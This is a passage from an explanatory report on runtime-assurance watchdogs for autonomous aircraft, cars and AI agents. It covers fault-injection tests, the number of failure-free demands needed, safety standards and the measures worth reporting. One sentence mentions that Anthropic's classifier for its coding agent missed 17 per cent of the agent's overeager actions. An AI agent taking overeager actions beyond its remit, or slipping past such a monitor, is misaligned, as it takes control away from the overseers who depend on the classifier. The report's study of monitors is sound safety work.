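A watchdog seldom has to intervene when the system it watches works well, so testers deliberately introduce faults and observe the response, a method called fault injection. The Collins team trained one network for the taxiing aircraft only on morning images and ran it at four in the afternoon. They trained another only on afternoon images and ran it at noon. In both demonstrations the watchdog intervened to keep the aircraft safe. Cofer gives no number of runs or failure rate, so the demonstrations show that the mechanism can work but not how reliable it is.

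*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) reports a larger test campaign with a simulated car. The car had to pass certain checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and reach its goal within its fuel budget. Tsai and Hariri injected faults into the route planner's commands. These faults made the car miss a checkpoint, approach a restricted area or waste fuel, without necessarily making it drive dangerously. They varied the traffic, the checkpoint layout and whether the planner partly recovered from the fault, and ran each of six set-ups 108 times.

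| Set-up | Missions completed | Infeasible missions detected | Runs entering a restricted area | Average uses of the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No watchdog | 44% | 0% | 31% | 0 |
| Driving safety only, looking ahead | 48% | 0% | 31% | 2.8 |
| Driving safety only, ORCA | 40% | 0% | 41% | 49.6 |
| Driving safety only, Simplex | 44% | 0% | 31% | 1.4 |
| Mission rules, present state only | 44% | 41% | 29% | 30.3 |
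| Driving safety and mission rules, looking ahead | 73% | 59% | 15% | 5.4 |

Each completion rate has a margin of error of eight or nine percentage points, so chance could explain the differences among the first five but not the larger improvement to 73 per cent. The watchdog that checked mission rules only against the present state detected many faults but did not raise the completion rate, because it often intervened after the car had lost much of its chance of success.

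The three driving-safety watchdogs had no rules about checkpoints, restricted areas or fuel, so they could not detect a breach of any, which helps explain the zeros. Tsai and Hariri designed both the faults and the watchdog that did best against them, so faults that someone else chose would be a harder test. Even with the best watchdog, about 29 of the 108 missions failed.

Testing a bad watched system on a real aircraft requires protection beyond the watchdog. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System* (2022) describes a hypothetical flight test in which a neural network flies as wingman to a piloted aircraft. An engineer on board switches on the network and its watchdog for each test, while a safety pilot stays ready to take over. Ancel (2024) describes NASA flight tests in which commands from the onboard safety system steered the aircraft in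 response to hazards.

### How many tests are enough

Suppose a watchdog fails on a fraction $p$ of demands, the occasions when it ought to intervene. If the demands are independent, the chance that it passes $n$ of them without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below $p$, testers need enough demands to bring this chance down to 5 per cent:

$$n \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

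For a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, this gives 2,995 demands. A watchdog that failed more often would have less than a 5 per cent chance of passing them all. If the testers plan to allow one failure, they need about 4,700 demands. If they repair the watchdog after a failure, the earlier successes may no longer count, because the watchdog has changed.

The demands also have to resemble those the watchdog will meet in service. Running one badly trained network down one runway 3,000 times in the same light is closer to one test than to 3,000. The F-16 system's 1,670 test recoveries without a failure would support a failure rate of about 1 in 560 at best, and only if the recoveries were independent and typical of real emergencies.

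The same formula applies to false alarms. To show that a watchdog wrongly stops fewer than 1 in 100,000 acceptable actions, testers need about 300,000 acceptable actions without a false alarm.

Aviation sets a far stricter target. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that a catastrophic failure must be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the life of all aircraft of one type. Those aircraft make between 100 million and a billion flights of about 90 minutes each, which implies at most about one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. After $n$ hours of testing without a failure, and with no other information, the chance of another $n$ failure-free hours is about even. Testing for a billion hours would take one aircraft about 115,000 years, and 95 per cent confidence in the failure rate would take three times as long.

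Aircraft makers reach the target by combining tests with prior evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that if the makers understand a component well enough to be 95 per cent confident that it contains no dangerous faults, $n$ hours without a failure make another $10n$ likely. The makers can also begin with the first year of service, when few aircraft are flying. If those aircraft will together fly 100,000 hours, 10,000 hours of testing may be enough, and the first year's experience helps to support the second. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that this reasoning may not apply to systems with machine-learning components, because nobody understands their inner workings well enough. This is a strong argument for a simple watchdog, since engineers can study it closely enough to have the prior confidence that they lack in the watched system.

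However, flight hours are a poor measure of a watchdog that seldom has to act. If it faces one real demand in every 10,000 hours, those first 100,000 hours contain about ten demands. Ten successes in ten demands rule out only failure rates above about 26 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Reaching 3,000 demands would take 30 million hours.

A watchdog that seldom acts can also break without anyone noticing. Let $\lambda$ be the rate of hidden breakdowns and $T$ the time between tests that would reveal them. A breakdown goes unnoticed for half that time on average, so the chance that the watchdog is broken when a demand comes is roughly

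$$\frac{\lambda T}{2}.$$

If a watchdog breaks down on average once in 100,000 hours and only a yearly test reveals the breakdown, it will be broken about 4.4 per cent of the time. A weekly test reduces this to less than 0.1 per cent. Such tests find worn-out parts and dead sensors but not a mistake in the bounds, which would remain however often the watchdog was tested.

### What the standards require

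ASTM F3269 is a standard for aircraft watchdogs. Its 2017 edition covered unmanned aircraft containing "complex functions", which include neural networks. According to Cofer, the goal was a watchdog good enough that the US Federal Aviation Administration would let operators change the complex function without recertifying the vehicle. The 2021 revision widened the title to aircraft systems in general and added runtime assurance to it. The standard describes how to build an aircraft system with a watchdog, but an aviation authority still decides whether a particular aircraft may fly.

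IEC 61508 is a general standard for electronic safety systems. Its 2010 edition defines four safety integrity levels for systems that face a demand no more than once a year, based on their average chance of failing on demand. The last column gives the number of failure-free demands needed to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that a system meets the upper limit for each level.

| Level | Permitted chance of failure on demand | Failure-free demands |
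|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

Passing this many tests does not qualify a watchdog for a level, because the numerical targets cover random hardware failures. The standard addresses design mistakes, including all software faults, through requirements for how engineers develop and check the system. The scale is still a useful comparison for AI agents. Anthropic's classifier for its coding agent missed 17 per cent of overeager actions, which would put it below level 1, though Anthropic did not design it to meet this standard.

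ISO/IEC TR 5469 is a 2024 technical report on functional safety and AI. It classifies AI by its role, from making decisions within a safety function to having no effect on one, and by how far existing safety standards can be applied to the technology. If the watched system is a neural network and the watchdog is a conventional program, the AI stays outside the safety function and the safety case is easier to make. The report gives guidance but sets no requirements, and ISO and IEC have since worked on a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, to add them. Because these documents change, a claim of compliance should name the edition.

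### Measures to report together

Designers should report both the share of dangerous actions the watchdog missed and the share of acceptable actions it blocked, because a watchdog can bring either number to zero by refusing everything or nothing. They should also report the share of time the fallback was in control and how much worse the watched system performed with the watchdog on than off. They may have to measure that difference in a simulator, where running without a watchdog harms nobody.

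A docking experiment by Hamilton and colleagues shows why the last two matter. The agents had trained without a watchdog but received a penalty for breaking the bounds. On their own, they docked successfully 79.6 per cent of the time and broke a bound on only 1.3 of the 741 steps in an average run. With a correcting watchdog that simulated its fallback, they succeeded 3.4 per cent of the time, and the watchdog intervened at every step. A report covering only safety would not show that this watchdog had made the spacecraft almost useless.

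Hobbs and colleagues also suggest reporting how much the watchdog changes commands, how close to the boundary it acts, and how large a region it leaves to the watched system. They measure activation by how long the fallback is in control, and note that this measure can be used to compare two watchdogs if both supervise the same system. Otherwise, a cautious watchdog supervising a careful system could seem less intrusive than a well-judged watchdog supervising a reckless one.

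### When a watchdog is the wrong tool

Some designs don't need a watchdog and should never reach this review. Hobbs and colleagues advise against one when a simpler controller would do, when ordinary testing is enough, or when engineers can check the complex controller exhaustively. If a thermostat can control a heater well enough, for example, there is no reason to install a neural network and build a watchdog around it. A controller that chooses among 10,000 stored commands might be small enough for engineers to examine every one.

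They also ask whether a failure would endanger people or the mission. A program that picks background music can fail without endangering either, so a watchdog would only add parts that can break. In their view, a watchdog may be appropriate when the system is critical, only a complex controller can do the job, and nobody can certify that controller by conventional means.

Even then, the watchdog has to be easier to verify than the system it watches, which Cofer lists as a potential problem. Bloomfield and Rushby find this hardest for machines that have to perceive their surroundings. A self-driving car's watchdog may need machine learning to recognise other vehicles, and then it has the same weakness as the driving software. They suggest guarding a watchdog that uses some AI with layers of simpler systems, and restricting the machine to narrow operating conditions. If no layer is simple enough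 to verify, a second neural network might still prevent some accidents, but it would not provide the guarantee the watchdog was added to give. Designers may do better to lower the car's speed or keep it on a closed road.
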